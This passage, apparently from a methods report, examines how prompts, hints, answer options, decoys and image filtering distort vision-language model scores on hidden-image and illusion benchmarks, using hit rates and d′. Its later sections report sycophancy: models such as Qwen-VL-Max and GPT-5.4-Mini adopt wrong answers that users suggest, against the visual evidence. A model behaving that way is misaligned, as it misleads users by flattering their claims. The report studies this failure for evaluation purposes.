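As with half-read words, the no-image control doesn't measure how much a hint helps a model that has a vague impression of the picture. Suppose the model makes out something with four legs. That might fit 50 of the 1,000 nouns, including tables and chairs, so a guess succeeds 2% of the time. If the hint limits the answer to 20 animals and eight of them fit, a guess succeeds 12.5% of the time. The no-image control would still give 5%, so the difference would count as perception after the correction for guessing.

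### Advice, examples and the answer itself on HC-Bench

Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, tried several of these hints on HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes. Half of the scenes hide text, in Latin letters or other scripts such as Chinese, and the rest hide objects such as faces, animals and vehicles. Half of the targets are common, such as the word "dog" or a bed, and half are rarer, such as the word "saccharine" or Cologne cathedral. Li and colleagues set ControlNet's strength between 1.2 and 1.4, because people could not see the hidden content at lower settings and the pictures looked unnatural at higher ones. A model had to give hidden text exactly but only had to give an object's general category, so "face" counted as correct without the person's name.

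The 11 models, all now superseded, included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They answered under four conditions that left the test picture unchanged:

- a direct question, which for objects asked what was in the image and whether it hid any other content;
- the direct question with advice to adjust contrast or brightness and to zoom in or out;
- worked examples, which paired other pictures with processed versions and the right answers;
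- a follow-up question that named the answer, for example by asking whether the image contained a cat silhouette.

Scores ranged from 0 to 10.71%. Since each half of the set has only 56 pictures, one more right answer raises a score by almost 1.8 percentage points. Adding up the right answers of all 11 models gives a clearer view of what each prompt achieved:

| Prompt | Hidden text (of 616) | Hidden objects (of 616) | Total (of 1,232) |
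|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Advice on how to look | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Worked examples | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Follow-up naming the answer | 6 | 17 | 23 |

With the advice, the models got one more picture right in total. The follow-up worked best with Mistral, which got six of the 56 objects right, or 10.71%. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 5.36%, which doesn't match the full results.) Six of the 11 models got nothing right even when the question contained the answer. A model that always agreed would have scored 100%, so these models weren't agreeing by default, though other models may behave differently.

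Peng and colleagues found similar resistance while training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read hidden text. They gave a frozen copy of the model the correct transcription and used its predictions to guide the training. At selected points where the model in training was about to report no text, the copy often favoured the empty answer too, despite having the transcription.

HC-Bench doesn't isolate the effect of naming the answer, because Li and colleagues asked the follow-up only after the direct question had failed. The model therefore got a hint and a second try together, and the new question could also have signaled that the first reply had missed something. No model scored lower with the follow-up than with the direct question, so the 23 right answers probably include the original eight and 15 new ones. If a second try at the direct question had the same success rate as the first, it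 would have produced about eight new right answers without a hint.

This estimate is rough, because a model that fails on a picture once will often fail on it again. It also fits some models badly, such as Mistral, whose jump from no objects to six is hard to explain by a second try alone. To separate the two effects, a tester could ask the naming question about every picture in a fresh conversation, and repeat the direct question in another.

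Newer models still do poorly on these pictures. On the unprocessed HC-Bench images, Peng and colleagues report scores of 5.4% for both Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.79% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why telling a model to squint does so little

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, ran a larger test of advice about how to look at an image. Their pictures hide digits, English letters or Chinese characters in realistic scenes or in visual noise, such as fine gratings. The researchers compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers when also told to imagine viewing the image as a person would when squinting or standing back.

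The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the characters correctly 87.5% to 97.7% of the time on a plain white background, but only 3.3% to 5.2% of the time in realistic scenes. Adding guidance to the prompt changed every model's average by less than two points, both in realistic scenes and in noise. Claude gained the most, rising from 3.5% to 5.2% in realistic scenes, and Gemini lost the most, falling from 25.8% to 24.0% in noise.

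Ten people scored about 99% on the same kinds of picture. The backgrounds distracted them at first too, but they squinted or moved back without being told to. Squinting changes the image that reaches a person's eye. A model without a tool to blur or shrink the picture can't make that change. Even when told to squint, it receives the same patches from its image encoder, with all the fine detail. This makes "squint" a fairly harmless hint for such a model, since it reveals little about the answer and does little to help the model see.

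### Naming the kind of thing: GestaltBench

The low GestaltBench scores mentioned at the start of this report came from prompts with quite strong hints. Each prompt by Pu and colleagues explains how the picture works, asks a question that names the type of answer, and requests a detailed description of the image. For hidden words, the prompt explains that elements of the scene also form large letters, tells the model to view the image as if from a distance or while squinting, and asks which English word is there. The prompts for colour plates tell the model to group dots of similar colour, and those for mirrored text tell it to flip the text mentally.

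Each model answered once per picture, without worked examples, retries or tools. GLM-5V-Turbo had the highest average of the models, 29.69%, compared with 66.43% for people. The paper is inconsistent about its prompts: according to one passage, the models received no task-specific hints, but according to another, the hint named only the type of target. The full prompts in the appendix give more help than either description suggests. A reader who saw only the first passage would mistake 29.69% for a score achieved without hints.

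The 11 models scored between 0.69% and 5.03% on hidden animals, even when the prompt named the type of answer. People scored 80%. The 576 pictures hide only birds, cats, dogs, mice, pigs and sheep, in equal numbers, so a model that answered "cat" every time would score 16.7%. The models usually described the style of the scene correctly and missed the animal.

A type hint therefore raises a score only if the model guesses. The closing request for a detailed description may have led these models to describe the visible scene instead. If the prompt had also said "if you are unsure, give your best guess", their scores could have risen to about 17% without any improvement in perception. The rest of the prompt can thus determine whether a type hint has a large effect or none.

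Pu and colleagues conclude that directed prompts improve detection, but their published results contain no run with a bare prompt to compare them with. The nearest thing is a test in which three models answered the same 60 questions as two of the human participants:

| Participant | Human question form (60 items) | Overall average (models: whole benchmark; people: 120 sampled items) |
|---|---|---|
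| GLM-5V-Turbo | 28.33% | 29.69% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 30.00% | 27.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.33% | 15.57% |
| People | 66.67% | 66.43% |

Each model's scores on the two sets of prompts differed by less than two questions out of 60, though the form covers only a sample of the pictures. This makes it unlikely that people did better merely because they had clearer questions. The comparison can't show how the models would have done without hints, because both sets of prompts named the type of answer.

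In another experiment on GestaltBench-style pictures, participants saw a grid of nine pictures and had to select every one that contained a named target, such as a hidden zebra. Naming the target did not give away the answer, because only two to four pictures contained it and selecting all nine would fail. Three models solved none of the 12 grids that used hidden words, hidden animals or animals drawn in text characters. People solved 96.43%, 32.14% and 78.57% respectively. On four other grids, which showed animals as patches of black and white, the models averaged 83.33% and people 57.14%. The models could evidently handle the format when they could recognise the animals.

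### Answer options as hints

A list of four options lifts blind guessing to 25%, and the choice of wrong options can make the question easier still. A model that makes out only a blurry outline with four legs can pick "cat" from cat, bicycle, tulip and clock, but it would need more detail to pick "cat" from cat, dog, fox and wolf. The no-image control would not reveal this difference, because a blind guesser would score 25% on both questions. Wrong options test perception better if they have roughly the same size and outline as the right one.

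The order of the options can also reveal the answer. In a 2026 experiment on counting the blocks in pictures of 3D objects, researchers made the correct number the third of five options every time. On average, 12 open models scored 39 percentage points higher than when they had to supply the number themselves. When the researchers removed the pictures, one of the models, Gemma4-31B, chose the third option every time and scored 100%.

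Anyone who assumed that guessing among five options succeeds 20% of the time would have mistaken this result for nearly perfect vision. Shuffling the options removes the clue from their order, but numerical options can contain another. If the test maker always adds two smaller and two larger numbers, the right answer is the middle value wherever it appears in the list. Running the test with the same options but no image would reveal either problem if the model uses the clue.

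An open question avoids these clues, but the tester has to decide which answers to accept. On HC-Bench, Li and colleagues checked the replies by hand to deal with synonyms and partial matches. They acknowledge that judging object categories this way is partly subjective. As a compromise, the tester can ask the open question first, record the answer, and offer the options in a separate conversation, then compare the two scores to see how much the list helped.

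### The case for hints

People often get hints too. Someone who shares a hidden portrait usually says there is something to find, and may suggest squinting. The human participants in GestaltBench also knew what type of answer to give. It would be unfair to withhold such hints from a model and then conclude that people see better.

A bare prompt can also miss an ability the model has. A model asked "What is in this picture?" may correctly describe a village without mentioning a hidden word that it would have found if asked to look. The bare prompt tests whether the model looks for hidden content unasked, so a hint is needed to test whether it can find that content on request. Which result matters more depends on the purpose of the test. For an image filter, for example, the hinted result matters more, because the operator can add "check for text formed by large shapes" to every prompt. Since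 the instruction is the same for every image, it doesn't reveal which ones hide text.

These are good reasons to allow some hints, but a hint can raise scores without improving perception. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the same hint helps equally when the right answer is different. A hint that makes a model compare two lines more carefully should help whether or not the lines are equal. If it helps with equal lines and hurts with unequal ones, it has mainly made the model say "equal" more often.

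For a question with two possible answers, the tester can separate these effects. Let *a* be the change in accuracy on pictures where the first answer is right, and *b* the change where the second answer is right. Then

average gain = (*a* + *b*) / 2

shift towards the first answer = (*a* − *b*) / 2

A hint that raises accuracy by 10 points on both kinds of picture has an average gain of 10 and no shift. If it instead raises accuracy by 10 points on one kind and lowers it by 10 on the other, the average gain is zero and the shift is 10. This split is approximate because a score near 100% can't rise much.

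When there are many possible answers, running the test with the hint but no image can serve the same purpose. Suppose the hint "it is an animal" raises a model's score from 10% to 14.5%, and the model gets 5% right with the hint but no picture. The correction for guessing gives (0.145 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 10%, so the hint has only improved the model's guesses. If the score rises to 30% instead, the corrected figure is about 26%, and the hint has probably helped the model use the picture, though perhaps only by letting it combine a vague outline with a shorter list of possible answers.

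### Guide marks and instructions in VI-Probe

The VI-Probe experiments allow this check because they include both original illusions and altered versions with a real difference. Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of help on their size illusions. In one experiment, they drew guide marks, such as alignment lines or measuring grids, over the pictures. In another, they told the model to judge only from what it could see, set aside prior knowledge and typical patterns, and weigh both "equal" and "not equal" against the picture.

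The guide marks should make a comparison easier whichever answer is right. Sun and colleagues report that, on average, the marks raised accuracy on the originals by 6.2 points and lowered it on the altered pictures by 6.9. Their listed results for the 15 individual models average +6.1 and −5.4 points, which leads to the same conclusion. The table applies the formulas above to those listed results, with "same" as the first answer.

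| Hint and model | Originals | Altered pictures | Average gain | Shift towards "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide marks, all 15 models | +6.1 | −5.4 | +0.3 | +5.8 |
| Guide marks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.1 | −17.9 | −6.9 | +11.0 |
| Instruction, all 15 models | −14.1 | +18.9 | +2.4 | −16.5 |
| Instruction, GPT-5 | −84.3 | +64.0 | −10.2 | −74.1 |
| Instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +26.5 | +13.3 | +19.9 | +6.6 |

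On average, the guide marks barely helped the models tell equal from unequal figures. They mostly made the models answer "same" more often. Sun and colleagues think the marks make the models recall the familiar illusion more strongly. This is plausible, since books often use such lines to prove that the figures in an illusion are equal. A tester using only the original pictures would have concluded that the marks improved perception.

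The instruction had the opposite effect, and GPT-5 changed by far the most. Its accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on altered pictures but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences once the instruction suppresses its memory. But a model that compared the figures accurately would also get the originals right. Random answers would score 25%, because credit requires correct answers to two opposite questions, and GPT-5 scored below that on the originals.

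When the equal shapes stood alone, without the surrounding figures that create the illusion, GPT-5 scored 100% with and without the instruction, so it had not simply started to answer "different" to everything. The surrounding figures may mislead its visual comparison once it stops relying on memory, or it may have taken the instruction as a sign that the usual answer to a familiar illusion was wrong. These results are compatible with both explanations.

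Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite responded differently to the instruction. Its accuracy on plain equal shapes fell from 97.52% to 64.46%, while its accuracy on plain unequal shapes rose from 56.36% to 77.60%. It became more likely to answer "different" even when there was no illusion, which probably accounts for part of its gain on the altered illusions.

Only three models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, improved on both the original and the altered pictures. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, improved most, from 11.57% to 38.02% on the originals and from 17.36% to 30.66% on the altered pictures. Its scores with a bare prompt had understated what it could do. But being told to consider "equal" and "not equal" in turn may have helped it understand the questions rather than see the pictures better, since it often gave the same answer to two opposite questions.

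### Prompts written to beat a test

Prompts written for a competition can mix these kinds of help. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that came second in a contest on original and altered illusions. The team altered most of the pictures to weaken the illusion, wrote a separate prompt for each type of illusion, and took a majority vote among five answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

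Some of their prompts point the model at the picture. For columns that may or may not be parallel, the prompt says to compare the gap between each column and an added red line at the top and at the bottom. A constant gap means "parallel" and a changing one means "not parallel", so the instruction is equally useful in both cases. By contrast, the prompt for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal because of the shapes at their ends, names the illusion, says which line will appear longer, and tells the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference is dramatic. A model that followed this advice without looking closely would do well on the original illusions but badly on subtly altered versions.

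The full system scored 98.57% on the original pictures and 82.38% on the altered ones. The Müller-Lyer prompt would produce a gap in this direction, but the scores cover seven types of illusion, and the changes to the pictures may also have contributed. Adding the special prompts and the voting raised the overall score from 73.10% to 90.48%. That score is the average of the accuracies on original and altered pictures, so a shift towards answering "equal" would, by itself, have left it roughly unchanged. Whatever the Müller-Lyer prompt did on its own, the prompts and voting together made the system better at telling real differences from illusory ones.

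General-purpose prompting helped much less. Zha and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a sample of 63 pictures, where it scored 62.75% without help. Four worked examples added 3.92 points, and asking the model to reason step by step added 5.88. In a sample this small, those gains reflect only a few pictures.

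## Questions that name the answer: telling agreement from seeing

The question "Is there a cat hidden here?" tells the model what to look for. If the picture hides a cat, "yes" is correct whether the model saw the cat, guessed, or agreed with the question. To interpret a "yes", a tester needs to know how often the model says "yes" when there is no cat.

One way to tell whether a model sees the hidden cat or is only agreeing with the question is to ask the same question about pictures without a hidden cat. Another is to keep the picture and use a decoy, a leading question that names something the picture doesn't contain, such as "Is there a horse hidden here?"

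### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The hit rate, *H*, is how often the model reports the named thing when it is there, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often it does so when the thing is absent. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models. The theory describes an observer who says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. An observer who gets more hits without more false alarms must be better at telling whether the thing is there.

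The sensitivity measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") captures this ability:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in both cases, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

Suppose a model says "yes" to 60% of the pictures that hide a cat. If it also says "yes" to 55% of the pictures that don't, d′ is 0.253 − 0.126, or about 0.13, so the model can barely tell the two kinds of picture apart. If it says "yes" to only 5% of the pictures without a cat, d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.9, even though the hit rate is still 60%.

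*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses d′ to test whether models can recognise individual animals, translates it into more familiar terms. For a model that leans neither way, a d′ of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, 1 to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. A second measure, the criterion *c*, describes the lean itself:

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

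A negative *c* means the model leans towards "yes", and a positive *c* means it leans towards "no". In the cat example, *c* is −0.19 when the false-alarm rate is 55% and +0.70 when it is 5%.

Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make z infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions before calculating each rate. With no false alarms in 20 questions, *F* then becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4%. A d′ based on so few questions is still very uncertain.

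### Where decoys come from, and how to choose them

The decoy method for multimodal models goes back to POPE, a 2023 test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, an error called object hallucination. Earlier work looked for unsupported objects in the captions that models wrote, according to *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026). POPE instead asks yes-or-no questions about both present and absent objects. It chooses the absent objects in three ways: at random, from those most common in the whole collection of pictures, or from those that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

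Co-occurring decoys are the hardest to reject, since a kitchen makes a fridge likely even when none is visible. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) finds that the share of "yes" answers generally rises from random decoys to common ones to co-occurring ones. The share was already high when the models received no picture, so part of the bias towards "yes" comes from the language model.

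The value of d′ therefore depends on the decoys. Decoys that resemble the right answer make the test stricter, just as similar wrong options do in a multiple-choice question.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 258 ordinary photographs and ten models. For each photograph, one of the ten, Qwen3.5-Plus, picked a visible object and an absent one that looked similar, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The ten models confirmed the visible object 97.4% of the time on average. When asked whether the absent object was there, they wrongly said "yes" 22.2% of the time.

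The researchers also asked questions that assumed the absent object was there, such as where in the picture the magazine was. The models failed to reject this false premise 56.5% of the time for similar objects and 27.2% for randomly chosen ones. When five models answered with extended reasoning switched on, their average accuracy on the questions about similar objects fell from 60.9% to 40.2%.

These failures are not all errors of perception. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), another test of false premises, notes that its measure can't separate failing to notice the error from harmlessly going along with the question. A person asked where the magazine is might also point to the newspaper without correcting the speaker. The test by Wang and colleagues also rewards denial. For three of its four types of question, the right response is to deny that the object is present, so a model that always did so would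 score 75% overall, above the 72.9% average of the ten models. Only its score of zero on questions about visible objects would show that it always gave the same answer.

### The same method with numbers hidden in dots

For *ColorBlindnessEval*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made 500 coloured-dot plates with numbers from 0 to 99 and tested nine models, all now superseded. They asked whether a particular number was in the image, naming the right number in one version of the question and a decoy, or wrong number, in the other. They also asked the models which number they saw, without naming one. The d′ values below follow from the published rates for five of the models.

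| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Right on the open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96.6% | 92.4% | 0.39 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.6% | 44.6% | 1.66 | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.0% | 22.0% | 1.54 | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 67.2% | −0.01 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.8% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 3.2% |

Qwen2-VL-72B has the highest hit rate of the nine models, but it also agreed with almost every wrong number, and it read only 3.6% of the plates when it had to supply the number itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with right and wrong numbers equally often. The two models with a high d′ are also the only ones in the table that read a substantial share of the plates on the open question, which suggests that d′ measures what it should.

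A low hit rate can be just as misleading, making a model seem unable to read numbers that it can read. Ling and colleagues also showed models plates without the background dots, which left the number plainly visible. The small Qwen2-VL-2B read 95.8% of these numbers when asked an open question, but answered "yes" only 2% of the time when asked whether the right number was there.

### Why a test without decoys can't be interpreted

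HC-Bench's follow-up question always names the true answer and never a decoy, so the false-alarm rate is unknown and neither a high nor a low score can be interpreted. With a hit rate of 95%, d′ would be 3.3 if the false-alarm rate were 5%, but zero if it were also 95%. With a hit rate of 4%, d′ would be zero if the false-alarm rate were also 4%, but 1.3 if it were 0.1%. The models' very low scores could therefore reflect a failure to see the hidden content, a reluctance to say "yes", or both.

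Borrowing a false-alarm rate from another test would not solve the problem, because a model's readiness to agree can differ greatly between tests. Qwen2-VL-72B agreed with 92.4% of the wrong numbers on the dot plates. When Li and colleagues tested it on HC-Bench, it scored only 5.36% on hidden text and 3.57% on hidden objects, even after the follow-up had named the right answer. The two tests used different pictures and wording, and the HC-Bench follow-up came after the model had already failed to find anything, which may have encouraged it to repeat its denial.

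Questions about geometric illusions need the same protection. VI-Probe provides it with pairs of opposite questions and with altered pictures. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach, using genuine illusions and fakes in which the difference was real. They asked how each figure looked and how it actually was. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. On the fake versions of the illusions it had got right, it answered both correctly only 14.3% of the time, while people scored 100%. Like decoys, the fakes revealed a failure that was hidden by GPT-4o's apparently superhuman score on the genuine illusions.

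### Pictures with nothing to find

Decoys show whether a model can tell one possible answer from another. For hidden-content images, a specificity test can also show whether the model reports something when nothing is hidden. Liu and colleagues ran one in their September 2026 study, using the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the same four kinds of processing as in their anagram test.

The test used 1,000 pictures with an outline hidden at the weakest setting, and four kinds of picture without a hidden target:

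- 1,000 matched scenes, made with the same settings as the pictures that hid something, but with ControlNet switched off;
- 1,000 generated scenes full of dense texture, such as brick, gravel or foliage;
- 960 scenes into which ControlNet had worked a meaningless pattern, such as stripes, spirals or a checkerboard;
- 10,000 ordinary photographs.

Every picture came with the same prompt. It stated that the image contained a hidden animal or object and asked for its name, but also told the model to answer "none" if nothing was hidden. The table gives the results as percentages of the pictures in each set.

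| Method | Named the hidden target | Reported anything, target hidden | Matched scenes | Dense textures | Meaningless patterns | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 0.70 | 3.50 | 2.30 | 1.30 | 2.81 | 10.54 |
| Blurred copies | 3.90 | 9.60 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 9.04 |
| Vote among seven versions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.45 |
| Recovered drawing | 36.30 | 61.5 | 3.80 | 5.20 | 2.92 | 5.28 |

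When the pictures were shrunk, the model named the hidden target in 0.70% of the images that had one, but reported hidden content in 10.54% of ordinary photographs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the model must give the right name to be correct on an image with a hidden target, while any name counts as a false alarm on an ordinary photograph. A model that noticed a hidden horse but called it a cow would get no credit.

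The second column of results allows a fairer comparison because it counts any report of hidden content. With shrinking, the model still does badly, reporting hidden content in 3.5% of the pictures that hid an outline and 2.3% of the matched scenes, for a d′ of 0.18. Compared with the photographs, d′ is −0.56, meaning that the model reported hidden content more often in the photographs, where there was none. With the recovered drawing, d′ is about 2.1 against the matched scenes and 1.9 against the photographs.

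The photographs may have drawn so many false alarms because they often show real animals and objects. A model told that the picture contains a hidden animal may name the dog in the foreground. The matched scenes differ less from the pictures that hide something, so they are the better comparison for testing whether the model detects the hidden outline. The photographs are more like the pictures a content filter has to handle.

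Even a d′ of 1.9 may not be enough for such a filter. Suppose one picture in 1,000 hides an outline. Among 100,000 pictures, the recovery method would flag about 62 of the 100 with a hidden outline and about 5,270 of the others. Only about one flag in 87 would be correct. Liu and colleagues caution that their results don't show how precise the method would be in use, where the share of pictures with hidden content is unknown.

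### What the option to answer "none" changes

Liu and colleagues had earlier shown the model the same kind of weakly hidden outlines with prompts that did not offer "none". Accuracy was higher with all four methods:

| Method | Without "none" | With "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Blurred copies | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Vote among seven versions | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Recovered drawing | 45.4% | 36.3% |

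The prompt with "none" also left out guidance that the earlier prompts had included for two of the methods. For shrinking and blurring, the earlier prompts included an explanation of how the pictures had been processed, and for shrinking also an instruction to focus on global shape. Removing this guidance may account for some of the drop in accuracy. The comparison is cleaner for the other two methods, whose earlier prompts contained no such guidance. Their accuracy fell too, so the "none" option itself probably discouraged some correct answers.

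This doesn't necessarily mean that the model saw less. A model that has to name something will sometimes be right by luck. The hidden outlines came from 50 targets in equal numbers, so a model that always named the same target would score 2%. The 2.8% for shrinking is barely above that. But when the prompt allows "none", a model may also give that answer if its impression is correct but weak. The lower scores therefore reflect both fewer lucky guesses and more caution, and we can judge how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of picture only by comparing these scores with the false-alarm rates.

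### When the user suggests an answer

A user can also name the answer by offering an opinion, as in "I see a wolf there. What animal is it?" Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. The cleanest experiments put the suggestion in the same message as the question, because if the user objects to an earlier answer, the model may also take the objection as a sign that its answer was wrong.

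In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) asked five models roughly 2,000 questions in three forms, with no suggested answer, with a correct one and with an incorrect one. Some of the pictures showed camouflaged objects or visual puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to work out the number of the parking space under a car. The correct suggestion was 87 and the incorrect one was 78. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

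| Model and type of picture | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, puzzles | 61% | 98% | 34% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, puzzles | 43% | 100% | 3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, puzzles | 13% | 46% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, camouflage | 69% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, camouflage | 48% | 57% | 43% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, camouflage | 49% | 71% | 31% |

On the puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy depended almost entirely on what the user said. It got fewer than half right unaided, but would have scored perfectly if a tester had supplied the right answers. It also gave up nearly all of its own correct answers when the suggestion was wrong, so it relied on the user even when it had some idea of the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed many suggestions about the puzzles but almost none about camouflaged objects, even though its unaided scores on the two sets were similar, so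 difficulty alone doesn't explain when a model defers to the user.

The wording of the suggestion also matters. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. They asked each model again only the questions it had first answered correctly, in a fresh conversation with a wrong answer added to the prompt. When the prompt only stated the wrong answer, the models adopted it 57.9% of the time on average. The rate was 45.1% when the user claimed authority, 39.8% when the user said that others agreed, and about 24% when the user expressed strong confidence.

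A plain statement had more effect than a confident one, perhaps because the models treated the plain statement as a fact supplied with the question and the confident one as an opinion to check. GPT-5.4-Mini adopted the plainly stated wrong answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 30.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some answers might have changed even without a suggestion, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A tester could measure this variation by asking the question twice without the suggestion and counting how often the answer changes.

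Suggestions may influence models more when the picture is hard to see. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025), Pi, Miao and colleagues tested older models with mild suggestions such as "I think the answer is …, but I'm really not sure", and with objections in a follow-up message. One model, InternVL2-Llama3-76B, changed 13.1% of its answers when it had a picture, but only 0.14% when a written description containing the answer replaced the picture. Lowering the pictures' resolution also made models change their answers slightly more often. For LLaVA-Next-8B, the rate rose from 18.6% to 22.3% at a sixteenth of the original resolution. If the same holds for hidden-content images, which models see poorly, suggestions could be especially influential there.

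In one part of Watanabe's October 2026 experiment, the prompt stated something false, such as that the bottom line was slightly longer, and then asked which line looked longer "even so". On plain pictures with no illusion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the false statement in 84% of the answers that named a side. On illusion pictures, where the false statement always contradicted the illusion, most of the answers that named a side matched the illusion. The picture, or what Sonnet had learned about such pictures, could therefore outweigh the kind of false statement that it tended to follow on plain pictures.

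The result for Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended reasoning is harder to interpret. When it named a side on the plain pictures, it chose the one the statement had not named 69% of the time, perhaps because it read "even so" as a sign of contrast. A model that contradicts the statement will pick the side favoured by the illusion, whether or not the illusion affects it. Without the plain pictures, this habit would have looked like resistance to a false suggestion.

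### The opposite error: denying too much

Training a model to resist what users tell it can reduce agreement, but may also make the model reject true claims. Pi and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on examples in which the user was wrong and the model kept to the right answer. After this training, the share of correct answers the model abandoned when the user disagreed fell from 13% to 0.55%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when the user was right also fell, from 34.4% to 6.2%.

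A second form of training taught the model to describe the picture and consider the user's claim before answering. It then abandoned only 3.5% of its correct answers and still corrected 28.9% of its wrong ones. The first percentage covers questions the model initially got right and the second covers those it got wrong, so they can't serve as a false-alarm rate and a hit rate. They still show why a test of agreement should include both correct and incorrect suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found the same problem in text-only models, which accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of correct suggestions after training against agreement.

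On a yes-or-no test with decoys, d′ can show whether such a change improved a model's judgement or merely made it say "no" more often. *CAST* (2026) describes a method of steering a model's attention to reduce hallucinated objects, and reports its effect on an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 3,000 POPE questions, half of them decoys naming common objects, false alarms fell from 274 to 120, but hits also fell from 1,360 to 1,277. These counts give a change in *c* from −0.21 to +0.18, which means a slight lean towards "yes" became a slight lean towards "no". They also give a rise in d′ from 2.23 to 2.45, which means the model became somewhat better at telling present objects from absent ones. If only the threshold had changed, cutting false alarms to 120 would have left about 1,190 hits.

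Accuracy alone can't distinguish agreement from seeing, because it depends on how often "yes" is the right answer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of building damage assessment, points out that when a test contains many positive cases, a model that says "yes" more readily can be more accurate even if it is no better at telling positive cases from negative ones. Changing the balance of the questions only changes which bias raises the score. Zhang and colleagues made "false" the right answer to 57% of the true-or-false questions in their illusion benchmark, to counter some models' tendency to answer "true", but a model that always answers "false" would then score 57%.

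A model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" can also change sharply with the prompt. When Ling and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-72B two worked examples before each dot plate, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", its hit rate fell from 96.6% to 0.4% and its false-alarm rate from 92.4% to 0.2%. The model went from agreeing with nearly everything to denying nearly everything, but d′ was low both times, at 0.39 and about 0.23, because it couldn't read the plates in either case.

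In practice, d′ is not perfectly independent of the lean. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by asking language models whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly the same answer to every text whatever the stated share. d′ changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, but the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. Small differences in d′ between two prompts are therefore weak evidence that one helps a model see better, particularly when the model gives almost the same answer every time.

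## Changing the picture instead of the prompt: shrinking, blurring and image tools

Unlike advice to squint, blurring a picture changes the patches that reach the language model. Tu and colleagues tested such advice and also gave the same models three filtered copies of each picture along with the original. The table compares the results for four of the six models on characters hidden in realistic scenes.

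| Model | Plain question | Told to imagine squinting | Given filtered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8% | 3.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 6.1% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 5.2% | 41.9% |

The filtered copies raised every model's accuracy by at least 38 points. All the prompts said that the picture contained a hidden character or word, so the gain didn't come from a stronger hint in the wording.

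### Why removing detail helps

Like squinting, shrinking a picture removes the fine texture that masks the hidden shape. Suppose a picture 1,024 pixels wide hides a letter whose strokes are 100 pixels across. Shrinking the picture to a width of 64 pixels replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with a single pixel of roughly their average colour. This averages out a row of bricks five pixels high but leaves the letter's strokes about six pixels across. At a width of eight pixels, each pixel would cover a block 128 pixels wide, and the strokes would disappear too. Blurring also averages neighbouring pixels but keeps the picture at its original size.

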